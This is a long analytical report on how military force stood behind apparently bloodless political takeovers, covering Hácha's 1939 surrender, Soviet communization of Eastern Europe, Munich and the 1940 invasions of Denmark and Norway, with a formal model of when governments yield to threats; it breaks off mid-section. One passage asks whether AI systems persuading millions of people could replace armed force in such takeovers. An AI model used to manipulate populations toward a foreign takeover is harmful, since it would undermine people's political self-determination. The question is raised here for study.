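# Military force behind bloodless political takeovers, and whether AI persuasion could replace it

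## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

In the twentieth century, several countries came under the control of a foreign power, or of a party loyal to one, with little or no fighting. Local politicians signed the papers, parliaments voted, and to the outside world it looked like a change of government rather than a war. In most of the well-known cases, though, an army was close by. It is not obvious how much the takeovers depended on the army and how much on propaganda, money and party organization.

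In March 1939, Adolf Hitler and the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed a short text that described Hácha's surrender of his country as voluntary. The *Agreement between Hitler and Dr. Hacha* (1939) says that Hácha had come to Berlin at his own request and had "confidently placed the fate of the Czech people and of their country" in Hitler's hands. The *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha* (1939), minutes taken by the German diplomat Walther Hewel, shows that Hitler threatened him before the signing. The meeting began at 1:15 a.m. Hitler told Hácha that the German army would invade at six, and that for every Czech battalion a German division, a force many times larger, would come. Hácha answered that resistance would be foolish, and asked how he was supposed to hold back a whole nation within four hours. According to the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the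 surviving German leaders after the war, Hermann Göring also threatened to destroy Prague from the air, a threat that Hewel's minutes omit. Hácha signed at 3:55 a.m., as Radio Prague International recounts in *March 15, 1939*, and Czech radio was soon telling people not to resist.

With only the agreement to go on, one might conclude that Hitler had talked a neighbor into submission.

### The claim in two strengths

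In its strong form, the claim is that subversion (hostile meddling by one state in another's politics, short of open war) never succeeds without coercive backing, meaning armed force that stands behind the political move. In its weak form, subversion succeeds far more often with such backing than without it. Let T stand for a successful takeover and B for coercive backing, and count over all attempts at subversion:

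- Strong: P(T | no B) = 0
- Weak: P(T | B) is much larger than P(T | no B)

The strong form makes backing necessary. Neither form implies that backing is sufficient, which would require P(T | B) = 1, and the historical record rules that out. A contributor to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXII-4*, a discussion of the historian Norman Naimark's book on Stalin and postwar Europe, points to the Danish island of Bornholm, from which Soviet troops withdrew, and to the different outcomes in Finland and Austria. Cases where the Red Army was present and no communist government followed are therefore consistent with the strong claim, though people often treat them as refutations.

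Kramer, in *Stalin, Soviet Policy, and the Consolidation of a Communist Bloc*, comes close to the strong form for one region and one decade. Kramer argues that without "direct or implicit Soviet military backing", communist parties could not have gained power in Eastern Europe except in Albania, Yugoslavia and perhaps, eventually, Czechoslovakia. In Albania and Yugoslavia the communists had their own armies of partisans, who had fought both the Germans and domestic rivals, so force was present even if Moscow did not supply it. Czechoslovakia is a harder case for the strong form. The communists there won 38 percent of the vote in May 1946, compared with 17 percent for the Hungarian party in 1945, and Kramer leaves open the possibility that they could eventually have taken power without Soviet backing.

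A single case would refute the strong claim if a foreign power's allies inside a country took over its government and nobody in that government had reason to fear an army. Such a case is hard to establish because the Soviet Union always had an army somewhere, and a determined defender of the claim could point to it after every successful takeover. To keep the claim testable, backing has to mean force that the target's leaders could see, or believed in, when they made their decision. Before looking at the outcome, one also has to decide whether that backing was present.

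Success also needs a definition. The claim is about control of the government, not smaller aims such as getting a neighbor to drop a minister or change a trade policy. Those would count as subversion on most definitions, and it would be surprising if they were never achieved without troops. Taking control is also different from keeping it. Béla Kun's communists ran Hungary briefly in 1919 with no Soviet army in reach, and the Soviet government could only watch "helplessly", as Kramer puts it, when their regime fell. Kun is at least a candidate counterexample if holding office for a few months counts as success, but his case fits the claim rather well if success means staying in power. The second definition seems more useful, since a state that attempts subversion presumably wants a government that lasts.

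No single case can refute the weak claim, so testing it requires comparing cases. The comparison is easy to get wrong, because armies may have arrived in places that were already vulnerable to a takeover. *World War II, Soviet Power and International Communism* (Mawdsley 2017) finds that the countries in the Red Army's path had other things in common. Prewar or wartime failure had compromised their governments and elites, and their people had made heavy sacrifices for no visible purpose. Kramer likewise attributes Soviet dominance as much to East European weakness as to Soviet strength. Any of these conditions might have helped a communist party even with no troops present.

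Another problem is that some parties never attempted a takeover. When Greek communists fought their opponents in Athens in the winter of 1944–45, Stalin complained to Georgi Dimitrov, the Bulgarian who had long managed Moscow's relations with foreign communist parties. "They were evidently counting on the Red Army's coming down to the Aegean," he said, and added that he could not send troops. He had advised against the fighting, as Mawdsley recounts. If a party held back on such advice, we can learn little from its case about what an attempt would have achieved. But the advice itself is some evidence, because Stalin was better placed than almost anyone to judge what these parties could do alone, and he did not think they could succeed.

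### The vocabulary

Subversion is hostile action by one state inside another's politics, short of open war, through local partners, propaganda, money or infiltration. Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth's history of the practice, *A Measure Short of War* (2025), uses a similar but broader definition, covering any "hostile, unwanted action" inside a rival's borders that aims to weaken its authority or alter its policies. According to Martial Fanga Agbor's review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, they regard subversion as cheap and flexible, a way to avoid choosing between war and peace, but think great powers underuse it against their equals for fear of escalation and damage to their reputations. *Subversion*, a summary from their publisher, Oxford University Press, adds that most of what people know about the subject concerns big powers manipulating small ones. The takeovers in this report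 also fit that pattern, so a finding about Finland or Czechoslovakia may not apply to a contest between equals.

Political warfare is the larger category. George Kennan, then director of policy planning at the US State Department, defined it in *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum* (Kennan, 1948) as "the employment of all the means at a nation's command, short of war". The memorandum covers open measures, such as alliances and American economic aid to Europe under the Marshall Plan, and covert ones, such as secret support for friendly groups abroad. Kennan thought the Kremlin's political warfare "the most refined and effective of any in history". If even the weak claim is right, a good part of that effectiveness came from the Red Army, and Kennan was wrong to credit it to propagandists.

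Coercive backing can be occupying troops, overwhelming force nearby, or a threat that the target merely believes. Romania was under occupation in March 1945, when a cabinet with more pro-Soviet ministers took office after what Mawdsley describes as a Soviet demonstration of force. Hácha faced the second form, an army that was mostly still across the border. A believed threat may have no usable army behind it, so the subject includes bluffs. All three forms involve compellence, the use of a threat to make someone do something.

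Local partners are people or parties in the target country who work with the outside power. When Hácha arrived in Berlin, he was the target of the threat rather than a local partner. A puppet government claims to be independent, but a foreign power set it up and controls it. The Baltic states are a standard example. Soviet troops moved into Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, forced their governments to comply with Moscow's demands, and eventually replaced them with governments that voted for "voluntary" incorporation into the Soviet Union.

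"Takeover" is a loose word. *The Anatomy of Communist Takeovers* (Hammond and Farrell, 1975) applies it to every communist route to power, from genuine revolution to free elections to installation by the Red Army, and Hammond lists twenty-two successful cases. Communization, which usually followed, was the transfer of a country's police, army, economy and elections to the control of a communist party. In Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, by Kramer's account, the communists first joined broad coalitions and took control of the interior ministry, where they gave the top jobs only to party members. From there they could purge the police and the army, censor the press, execute alleged collaborators and frighten other parties' ministers out of office. Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian party leader, later called this "salami tactics" because it removed the opposition in slices. When elections came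 later, Moscow permitted a free vote in Hungary in November 1945, saw its party humiliated, and in 1946 and 1947 helped falsify results in Poland, Romania and Hungary.

"Bloodless" describes only how power changed hands, not what happened afterward. The Red Army took eastern Poland and the Baltic states without full-scale combat. In eastern Poland, Soviet troops and security forces then carried out mass deportations and killings, including the murder of more than 20,000 Polish officers near Katyń in 1940. In the Baltic states, Soviet forces fought armed resisters for years after the war, with great cruelty by Kramer's account. The repression may have made later takeovers quieter, because a government that knew what had happened in a neighboring country would give in more readily.

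### Pacts, parties and armies

On 23 August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact. In a secret protocol they divided Eastern Europe into spheres of influence, areas where one great power dominates and the other does not interfere. For the small states in between, this mattered about as much as any troop movement, because it removed the neighbor best able to help them. Under this division, the Soviet Union took eastern Poland, the Baltic states and parts of Romania. Finland refused Soviet demands and fought. In October 1944 Stalin accepted a looser arrangement for the Balkans and the Danube, proposed by Winston Churchill, the British prime minister. Britain would have most of the influence in Greece, the Soviet Union would have most of it in Romania and Bulgaria, and the two would share influence about equally in Hungary and Yugoslavia. Mawdsley comments that the division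 reflected military realities. Soviet troops were already in Romania and Bulgaria, and British troops were landing in Greece that month.

The Soviet Union's local partners came from the Communist International, or Comintern, which communists from more than two dozen countries founded in Moscow in 1919. Its leadership described it in the Comintern's dissolution resolution (1943) as the "directing center" of the international workers' movement, and its statutes and resolutions bound the member parties. After the 1939 Nazi-Soviet pact, the Comintern instructed French and British communists not to support the war against Germany, and it reversed the order when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Von Geldern observes in *End of the Comintern* that such rules limited the parties' room for maneuver at home. The Comintern had achieved little by the end of the 1930s, when most of its parties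 were illegal and the few that could work openly almost never came close to entering a government.

Stalin dissolved the Comintern in May 1943. He told his colleagues that directing everything from one center had become impractical, and that the parties would be stronger if they no longer looked like "agents of a foreign state". Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *Joseph Stalin and the Dissolution of the Comintern* (2023), argues that Stalin did not intend to give up control and wanted goodwill and supplies from his Western allies. Later events support this. A secret department of the Soviet party took over much of the Comintern's work, and in the spring of 1944 it was sending weapons to communist partisans in Poland. In 1947 Moscow brought the ruling communist parties and those of France and Italy into the Cominform. Naimark, Pons and Quinn-Judge call it a "purported successor"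 in their *Introduction to Volume II* of *The Cambridge History of Communism*.

The great change between the 1930s and the late 1940s was where the soldiers were. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the armies stood roughly like this:

| Place | Troops on the ground |
|---|---|
| Baltic states, prewar eastern Poland | Red Army; Moscow had reabsorbed the territory |
| Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary | Red Army |
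| Czechoslovakia | Red Army in most of the country, including Prague; American troops in the west |
| Germany and Austria | Red Army in the east, including Berlin and Vienna; Western armies in the west |
| Yugoslavia, Albania | Communist partisans, with no significant Soviet force |
| Finland | No Soviet occupation, but the Red Army next door |
| Greece | British troops |
| Italy, France | American and British troops |

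Outside Europe, Soviet troops were also in northern Iran, and in August 1945 they entered Manchuria and northern Korea.

Stalin himself linked political control to military reach when he told the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas during the war, "Everyone imposes his own system as far as his army can reach." The wording is Djilas's, though Kramer notes that a Soviet transcript contains something very similar. The remark may not reflect a plan. Naimark (2010), in *The Sovietization of Eastern Europe, 1944–1953*, cautions that there is very little evidence Stalin had firm ideas in 1944–45 about building a communist bloc, so he may have decided what to do with the army only after it was in place.

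In the defeated countries that had sided with Germany, the victors had a legal instrument as well as troops. Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland each signed an armistice, and an Allied Control Commission supervised how the country carried out the terms until a peace treaty replaced the armistice. The Soviets largely controlled these commissions. A Soviet marshal signed the Romanian armistice of September 1944 on behalf of all three Allies. The statute for Hungary that Marshal Voroshilov circulated in 1945 gave the chair to a representative of the Soviet armed forces. In Bulgaria, according to State Department correspondence from January 1945, the Soviets held that their command would keep directing the commission after Germany's defeat, though with a somewhat smaller role, while Washington reserved the right to reopen the matter. According to Șandru's *Comisia Aliată (Sovietică) de Control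 și frontierele României*, the commission in Romania systematically overstepped the powers that the armistice gave it.

A commission thus gave Soviet officers a lawful reason to be involved in a government's business every day, which let the Soviet Union use its army for influence without moving it. Unlike the other countries, Finland had a commission but no occupation, so it may help separate the effect of the commission from the effect of the troops.

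Could AI systems that persuade millions of people individually replace the armed force behind these takeovers? Or would they only make it easier for a state that already has such force to exploit it?

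## How a threat can make a government give in without a fight

To judge whether persuasion could replace an army, we need to know what the army contributes to a takeover in which it hardly fires a shot. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something and making its owner hand it over. Most later work starts from this distinction.

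An army that seizes a city by brute force has to use its strength, and it succeeds if the defenders are too weak to stop it. Coercion works through the defenders' own choice, because they comply to avoid harm that the other side could inflict but has so far held back. A coercive threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, so a quiet takeover is poor evidence that violence played no part. Schelling's example is Denmark, which submitted because of the threat of violence and came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards.

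A state strong enough to conquer a country may still prefer to coerce its government, because brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation. "By force alone we cannot even lead a horse to water," Schelling writes. In March 1939 the German army could have taken Prague against any Czech resistance, but it could not itself have supplied Hácha's signature or a timely Czech radio broadcast telling people not to resist. A takeover meant to look like a change of government consists largely of such acts, which someone with authority in the target country has to perform.

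### Deterrence, compellence and the ultimatum

Deterrence, the counterpart of compellence, uses a threat to stop someone from acting. Schelling explains the difference with cars in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book. A driver who parks across a road deters others by sitting still, which leaves the next driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants to make the parked car move has a harder job, because he must drive too fast to stop and still leave the other driver time to get out of the way. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, complains that even a draft of American joint military doctrine misused "compellence" to mean what Schelling called brute force.

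Takeovers involve compellence, since a government has to hand something over, and this brings several difficulties that deterrence mostly avoids. The threat needs a deadline, or the target can keep delaying, but too short a deadline makes compliance impossible. The four hours Hitler gave Hácha were almost too short. The target also has to know how much it must give, and a demand to "cooperate" has no obvious end, unlike "stop where you are". Finally, compliance is hard to disguise. A state that has backed away from an attack can say it never planned one, but a government that gives up its border or its ministries can hardly claim it was about to do so anyway.

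Alexander George and William Simons write in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994) that a full ultimatum contains a specific demand, a time limit, and a threat of punishment. The threat has to be believable, and painful enough that complying looks better. Schelling adds an assurance that the pressure will end if the target complies, because a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. Any force used with the demand should be just enough to show resolve. George's example is President Kennedy's order in April 1961 that American "civilian advisers" in Laos put on their uniforms.

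George reserves the term coercive diplomacy for defensive uses, where a state tries to make an opponent stop or undo something, and calls the offensive kind blackmail. By his definition, Hitler was blackmailing Hácha. Both work in much the same way, so coercive diplomacy here means any attempt to compel an opponent with a demand, a threat and often an inducement, while holding force back or using it sparingly. George also ranks demands by ambition, and puts a change in the opponent's government at the outer limit of what the strategy can achieve. A takeover is an extreme version of that demand.

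### The yielding condition

A simple calculation shows how these conditions combine. Suppose a government values its independence at 1. If it gives in, it loses L and keeps 1 − L. If it refuses, the other side carries out the threat with probability q. The government wins the resulting war with probability w, and suffers war damage C whether it wins or loses.

After a refusal, then, there is a probability of 1 − q that nothing happens and the government keeps the full 1. With probability q it gets a war, which is worth w − C to it on average. Refusing is therefore worth

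(1 − q) × 1 + q × (w − C) = 1 − q(1 − w + C)

and giving in looks better when

**L < q(1 − w + C)**

This is the yielding condition. The part in brackets is the average loss from a war, counting both independence and damage, and q is the chance that the war comes. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, by the political scientist Todd Sechser, uses nearly the same rule. In its basic model, a target accepts any demand no larger than the coercer's chance of winning plus the target's own cost of war, which is the yielding condition with q fixed at 1. Letting q vary matters for takeovers because a government under threat usually has to guess whether the army will really come.

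As an example with invented numbers, suppose a small state has a one-in-ten chance of winning a war (w = 0.1), a war cost of 0.3, and a loss from giving in of L = 0.6. It would lose 1.2 on average by fighting, which is more than its independence is worth, because it would probably be defeated and would suffer the war's damage as well. Giving in looks better once q exceeds 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. If propaganda and friendly politicians convince the government that the takeover would be milder than it feared, and the perceived L falls to 0.3, then q need only exceed 0.25. The same army, without moving any troops, could then make the government give in when q is between 0.25 and 0.5, which it could not do before.

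| Situation | L | w | C | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Persuasion makes giving in look milder | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Defender expects even odds in a war | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Attacker also threatens to bomb the capital | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Giving in means losing everything | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.83 |

A government might hand over everything, as in the last row, if it is nearly certain of an invasion that it cannot stop, because refusing would mean losing everything and suffering a war as well. Hácha was roughly in this position, since he knew the hour of the attack and had almost no chance of stopping it.

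If q is 0, the right-hand side is 0 regardless of w and C. The government then gives in only if L is negative, meaning that it prefers the takeover to independence. Persuasion, by people or by AI systems, would have to bring the government to that preference. With a believable threat, persuasion only has to close whatever gap the threat leaves. The strong claim in effect predicts that no government will ever come to prefer a takeover without such a threat.

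### How subversion changes the terms

The most obvious target for subversion is L. Local partners can describe the takeover as a coalition or a treaty of friendship, and the outside power can add inducements such as trade or territory. Levy's survey of George's work, *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, lists the use of such inducements alongside threats among George's themes. According to Zagare (2022), theorists know less about this combination than about threats alone.

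Another way to lower L is to demand less at a time. Schelling compares salami tactics to a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts wading. In the starting example, a demand for a tenth of the country's independence needs a q of only about 0.08, so a threat to invade over one ministry can work even though it is hard to believe.

Troop movements raise q, and so do officials who tell their colleagues that the invasion is already decided. Because the defender acts on its own estimate, a false threat can work as well as a real one until somebody tests it. The coercer can also make it look as if he could not stop the harm. In February 1938 Hitler told the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, that paramilitaries would follow the German troops into Austria. Schelling quotes him as saying, "No one will be able to hinder the vengeance,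 not even myself."

Subversion can lower w by placing unreliable officers in the army or by cutting the country off from anyone who might help it. This matters most against a defender with a real chance of winning, because a very weak state already expects to lose. If w falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the q needed in the example drops from 0.75 to 0.5, but a further fall to zero lowers it only to 0.46.

The outside power can also change who makes the decision. Schelling observes that coercing a government may require a shift in the authority of particular people or factions, and that Japan's surrender in 1945 involved such shifts as much as changes of mind. Each minister has his own L. It may be negative for a minister loyal to the foreign power, so he would give in without a threat, but it may have taken a threat to get him appointed. At the same meeting in 1938, Hitler demanded that Schuschnigg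 give key cabinet posts to people he named. One of them, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, became interior minister, and a month later he was chancellor and German troops were in Austria.

### How often threats have worked

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 cases (41.4 percent). Two studies of deterrent threats that he cites found success rates of about 50 and 59 percent. This fits the common view that compelling a state to change is harder than deterring it from acting, although Sechser warns that the two kinds of threat arise in different conditions. Only 23 of the 210 cases included a demand about the target's leaders or regime.

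A show of force seems to make a threat much more likely to succeed. Half of the 162 threats made with one succeeded, compared with 6 of the 48 made without one. We would expect this if mobilization raises q. But some of the gap probably has another cause, because states that mean their threats are more likely to mobilize, and some of the other 48 may have been idle demands that nobody took seriously.

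More surprisingly, challengers succeeded in 36 percent of cases when they spent more on their armed forces than the target, and in 60 percent when they spent less. Nuclear states that threatened non-nuclear ones got full compliance 6 times out of 33.

These percentages don't measure how often coercive backing succeeds in general, because Sechser leaves out threats without an explicit demand. He wants cases where both sides understood what the challenger was asking for, which is reasonable for his purposes. But this excludes cases where an occupying army sways a cabinet vote without its officers having to state a threat, and cases where a government gave way before anyone made a demand. If unstated threats are the most effective, the dataset is missing many of the successes that matter most for takeovers.

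### Why strong states' threats fail

A strong state can make w small and C large, so the yielding condition suggests that it should get its way more often. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that targets resist because they are thinking about the next demand. A government that gives in once shows that it can be pushed, so L includes everything the coercer may ask for later. The coercer could make up for this added loss with smaller demands or side payments if it understood how large the loss was. Sechser argues that militarily strong coercers are more likely to underestimate it, so they offer too little.

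Sechser's main case is Finland in the autumn of 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland, and a border farther from Leningrad. Sechser recounts that at one point Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and kept asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns refused the main demands, and the Red Army attacked on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up ceding more territory than Stalin had first demanded. Taking the deal might not have protected Finland, since the Baltic states accepted Soviet bases that same autumn and lost their independence the following summer. *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022), from the University of Virginia's Batten School, applies the argument to Ukraine, which Russia invaded after its threats had failed there too.

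The underlying issue is the assurance problem. As Schelling puts it, a coercer who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" also has to convince the target that he will not then ask for a second mile. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul and co-authors, argues that power makes this harder because it strengthens threats but weakens promises of restraint, so a powerful state also needs a reputation for restraint. They tested the theory in a survey experiment that asked Americans about a hypothetical dispute with China, a very different situation from that of a president facing an imminent invasion.

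The assurance problem should be worst in a takeover, because the target often hands over what it would need to resist the next demand. A government that has lost its border fortifications or its police has a lower w when that demand comes, and both sides know this in advance. Austria stayed independent for about a month after Schuschnigg's concession.

Sechser also offers a rival explanation for the poor record of strong states. In his later bargaining model, threats can fail even though the coercer makes no mistake. Suppose the coercer does not know whether his target is tough, with a war cost of 0.1, or weak, with a war cost of 0.3, and a war would cost him 0.1. He can make a small demand that either type would accept, or a larger one that only the weak type would accept. The larger demand is the better bet if the chance of facing a tough target is below (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.5.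 If the coercer becomes stronger, so that war costs him only 0.02 and costs either type of target 50% more than before, the cutoff rises to about 0.64. He then makes the larger demand more often and fails more often, but still does better on average.

If this is right, the low success rate of strong states reflects how much they ask for and is only weak evidence about whether armies help. This also answers an objection on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the dataset, taken at face value, makes military weakness look like an asset in coercion. A weak state presumably makes a threat only when it has a particular reason to expect success, so the threats actually made are not a representative sample. Both explanations can be true, and Finland fits both, since Stalin asked for a lot and also misjudged the Finns. But the bargaining explanation seems more convincing across the 210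 cases, because it does not require powerful governments to keep making the same mistake for eighty years.

Some scholars dispute the idea that giving in invites further demands. Treisman (2004) argues that when a state has limited resources and several enemies, appeasing one of them may save its strength and help it deter the others. This argument works well for an empire but less well for a small country with one enormous neighbor. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, which uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalog American presidents' compellent threats since 1970, also reports results that cast doubt on the standard theories of reputation and assurance.

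### What the inequality leaves out

The yielding condition assumes that everyone in a government shares one set of estimates. Real cabinets disagree about whether the army is coming and what life would be like afterward. The condition may hold for the president but not for the generals, and the outcome then depends on whose orders the troops follow. Some ministers may welcome the threat because it helps them against their rivals.

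Honor is harder to fit in. In experiments with the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse. People often refuse a low offer, even though they then get nothing. Governments do something similar. Schelling thought that almost everyone in Washington in the late 1950s would have been relieved to see Quemoy, an exposed island held by America's Chinese ally, sink into the sea, yet the United States would not give it up under pressure. One could count humiliation as part of L, but then L depends on the threat. A more explicit or public threat raises q but also makes it more humiliating to be seen to obey, so it can make a government less likely to give in. Schelling suggests that vague or private demands are easier to meet for this reason. A document that calls a surrender voluntary may help in the same way.

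Every input to the condition is a belief, and both sides can be wrong at once. Stalin did not think the Finns would dare to fight, and Sechser judges that the Finns also overestimated their bargaining position. Two governments can end up in a war that neither wanted even when each acts sensibly on its own estimates.

Sechser also lists the absence of third parties as a limitation of his model, and the yielding condition leaves them out too. An ally can raise w if it will fight, and lower q if its promise makes the attacker hesitate. In the starting example, a government that expects even odds because of a foreign guarantee holds out unless q exceeds 0.75. If the guarantor backs out and w falls to 0.1, a q of just over 0.5 is enough, so the government may quickly give in even though the army it faces hasn't changed.

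## Governments that faced an ultimatum: Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, 1938–1940

Czechoslovakia faced an ultimatum in September 1938. It had an alliance with France, a fortified border and, by the end of the month, more than a million soldiers, yet it handed the border over without a battle once France and Britain withdrew their support. It lost the rest of its territory six months later. In April 1940, Germany gave Denmark and Norway nearly identical demands on the same morning. Denmark accepted within about two hours, while Norway refused and fought for two months.

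### Czechoslovakia in September 1938

Hitler wanted the Sudetenland, the border regions where most of Czechoslovakia's three million Germans lived. Konrad Henlein, who led the Sudeten German Party, Hitler's local partner, had agreed with him to keep raising demands until Prague had to refuse. The tactic failed in early September, as Binar explains in *The Defence Sector and Its Effect on National Security* (2018), because the government granted everything the party had asked for. The party then tried a revolt, which the army quickly put down. Subversion had produced only an offer of autonomy, and even that came under German and British pressure, so Hitler had to threaten war to get the territory itself.

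Schuschnigg had resigned that March under threat of invasion and ordered Austrian troops not to resist, so German territory now almost surrounded the Czech lands. Czechoslovakia still had about 10,000 light bunkers, 250 heavy ones and 350 tanks, and could mobilize the equivalent of some 40 divisions. But mobilizing carried a political risk. In May the government had called up reservists after its intelligence service reported eight to ten German divisions massing in Saxony. Foreign investigators found no such force, and Britain and France blamed Prague for making the crisis worse. President Edvard Beneš remembered this when his generals asked for a general mobilization in mid-September, and he let them call up only one year's reservists.

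Britain and France then told Prague to hand over the districts with a German majority. The cabinet agreed on 21 September, and public anger forced it to resign. A new cabinet under General Jan Syrový ordered general mobilization and expected war.

On 29 September, while British, French, German and Italian leaders met in Munich, the generals told Beneš that they wanted to fight even without allies. Only the chief of staff, Ludvík Krejčí, set a condition, that Poland stay neutral. Beneš refused. Overnight the four powers agreed that Germany would get the Sudetenland and warned Prague that it would have no diplomatic or military support if it rejected the deal.

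The next morning Beneš asked the same generals to assess the military situation. They answered that the army could not fight without allies. If France stayed out, so would Yugoslavia and Romania, and the Red Army could not reach the country. The general in charge of the fortifications said they would hold for fourteen days at most. According to Binar, nobody at the meeting called for fighting at all costs after that, and two halfhearted attempts by officers to install a military government in early October failed. Losing the allies had lowered w, the chance of winning, but the generals seem to have accepted this only when they were asked to assess the situation.

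### Should Czechoslovakia have fought?

The military historian Murray (2014) argues that Germany was far weaker in 1938 than a year later. It had three armored divisions, all with light tanks, compared with ten by May 1940, three of them equipped with captured Czech tanks. Barely half of the air force's combat planes were ready to fly. Germany was also running out of oil and foreign currency, and an official committee reported that tension lasting past 10 October would have made "a catastrophe inevitable". P. E. Caquet likewise argues in *The Bell of Treason* that Britain and France could have stopped Hitler in 1938, although *WWII historian's new book views Munich agreement through Czech eyes*, a review in The Jerusalem Post, finds that he sometimes tilts the evidence.

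Czechs who wanted to fight had arguments too. Emanuel Moravec, a colonel who wrote for the newspapers, pointed to Serbia in 1914 and Romania in 1916. Invaders largely overran both countries, but both ended the war on the winning side. (Moravec later became a minister in the German-controlled government in Prague.) The fourteen-day estimate was also less bleak than it sounds, because the bunkers were meant to delay the Germans while the army mobilized, and the army had mobilized by 30 September. France might also have been shamed into honoring its alliance if Czechoslovakia had been visibly fighting.

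A weakness of this case is that most of the evidence concerns what Britain and France could have done. Germany had left only a few divisions in the west, but this would have helped the Czechs only if the French attacked, and Murray doubts that they would have attempted much. He also writes that the Poles hoped to seize Czech territory if the Western powers stayed out, so Krejčí's one condition for fighting alone would probably not have been met. A fifth of the population was German, and the army could hardly rely on all of its German conscripts. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had privately concluded in March that nothing could save Czechoslovakia from being overrun.

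Giving in was reasonable given what Beneš knew that morning. The governments that forced the decision on him are harder to defend. Jeffrey Record, in a monograph for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, warns that appeasement looks clearly wrong only in hindsight. Western leaders did have gloomy staff forecasts, and they overestimated German air strength. But the British chiefs of staff had become more confident by late September, and Chamberlain's cabinet never discussed what a war would look like a year later, with Czechoslovakia gone.

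If Beneš misjudged anything, he probably underestimated L, the loss from giving in. He formally gave up only a border region, but it contained the country's fortifications.

### Hácha in Berlin

By March 1939 those fortifications were in German hands. The head of military intelligence warned the government in Prague that an occupation was imminent, but it did not believe him. According to Peter Demetz's *Prague in Danger*, he packed part of his archive and landed in London with his officers at about the time Hácha's train reached Berlin on 14 March. At noon that day, the Slovak parliament had voted for independence with German support. The state that Hácha had come to represent no longer really existed, according to Prague Castle's *Emil Hacha*.

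In Hewel's minutes, Hitler calls his decision to invade irrevocable, and when Hácha asks whether the Czech army could be disarmed another way, Hitler says it could not. He offered Hácha a choice only about what would happen after the invasion. The Czechs would have autonomy and "a certain amount of national freedom" if the German troops could enter peacefully, but if the Czech army fought, he would destroy it and grant nothing.

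Accounts differ on when Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha told a Czech writer in April that Göring had said everything, including the castle and the cathedral, would go flying into the air within hours. "And then I signed," he added. Henderson, the British ambassador, wrote in a letter printed in the *British Blue Book* (1939) that Göring did not deny the threat but said he had made it only after Prague had agreed to everything, when the Czechs warned that some battalion might still open fire. The invasion was real, but Göring admitted after the war that nobody had ordered a bombing and that he had thought the threat might hurry things along.

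Göring's bluff about bombing may have mattered less than its fame suggests. If the minutes are right, Hácha had already called resistance foolish in Hitler's study, before the talks in which Göring pressed him. The invasion alone gave him reason enough to sign. The bombing threat probably made him sign and telephone Prague quickly. He took some comfort in the idea that his signature bound only himself, because neither parliament nor the nation had anything to do with it.

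### Denmark on 9 April 1940

Germany wanted Norway's harbors, and Denmark, with which it had no dispute, was on the way. The Danish history *Danmark besat* describes the foreign minister, Peter Munch, as the leading advocate of the view that Denmark could not defend itself and had to accommodate Germany. Denmark had mobilized 30,000 men when war broke out in September 1939 and then sent most of them home. In the first days of April, Denmark received reports from across the border of German preparations, and on 8 April three German warships sailed through Danish waters. The Danish forces did nothing because the government did not want to provoke an attack, according to HistorieLab's *Invasionen 9. april* (2025).

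Denmark had about 14,500 soldiers that morning. Germany sent two infantry divisions, a motorized brigade and more than 500 aircraft. At about four o'clock the German envoy telephoned Munch. According to a popular magazine account on Magzter, he said German planes would destroy Copenhagen unless Danish troops stood down. German troops crossed the border at 4:15 and landed in Copenhagen's harbor at around the same time. About 800 men landed there, according to a report read at the Nuremberg trial and available on the French history site PHDN. They blew open the gate of the old fortress, captured its garrison without a fight, and went on to the royal palace, where they shot three guards.

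The king and his senior ministers met at 5:30 a.m. while German bombers circled low over Copenhagen, according to Nationalmuseet, Denmark's national museum. The planes dropped leaflets in clumsy Danish. At six the government decided to stop fighting. Bunkermuseum Hanstholm's *9th April 1940* puts the death toll at 16 Danes and two or three Germans.

The terms were mild for an ultimatum. Germany threatened to crush Denmark's forces unless it surrendered, but the German memorandum also promised not to touch the country's territory or political independence. As Olesen recounts in *Besættelsestiden 1940-1945* (2014), Munch's reply accepted the occupation "under protest", and the king and government immediately told Danes not to resist.

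### Norway's refusal, and Quisling's six days

In Oslo, the German envoy, Curt Bräuer, gave the Norwegian foreign minister, Halvdan Koht, much the same memorandum before dawn. Koht took it to the cabinet and soon returned to say that Norway would not submit voluntarily and that the fighting had already begun. In the narrows south of the capital, an old coastal fortress had hit the German cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying the troops and officials assigned to take over Oslo. The ship sank a few hours after the attack began. German airborne troops marched into the city that afternoon, but by then the king, the cabinet and most members of parliament had left by train.

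Norway was hardly ready for war. The cabinet had ordered only a partial mobilization during the night, which under army rules meant that call-up notices went out by post.

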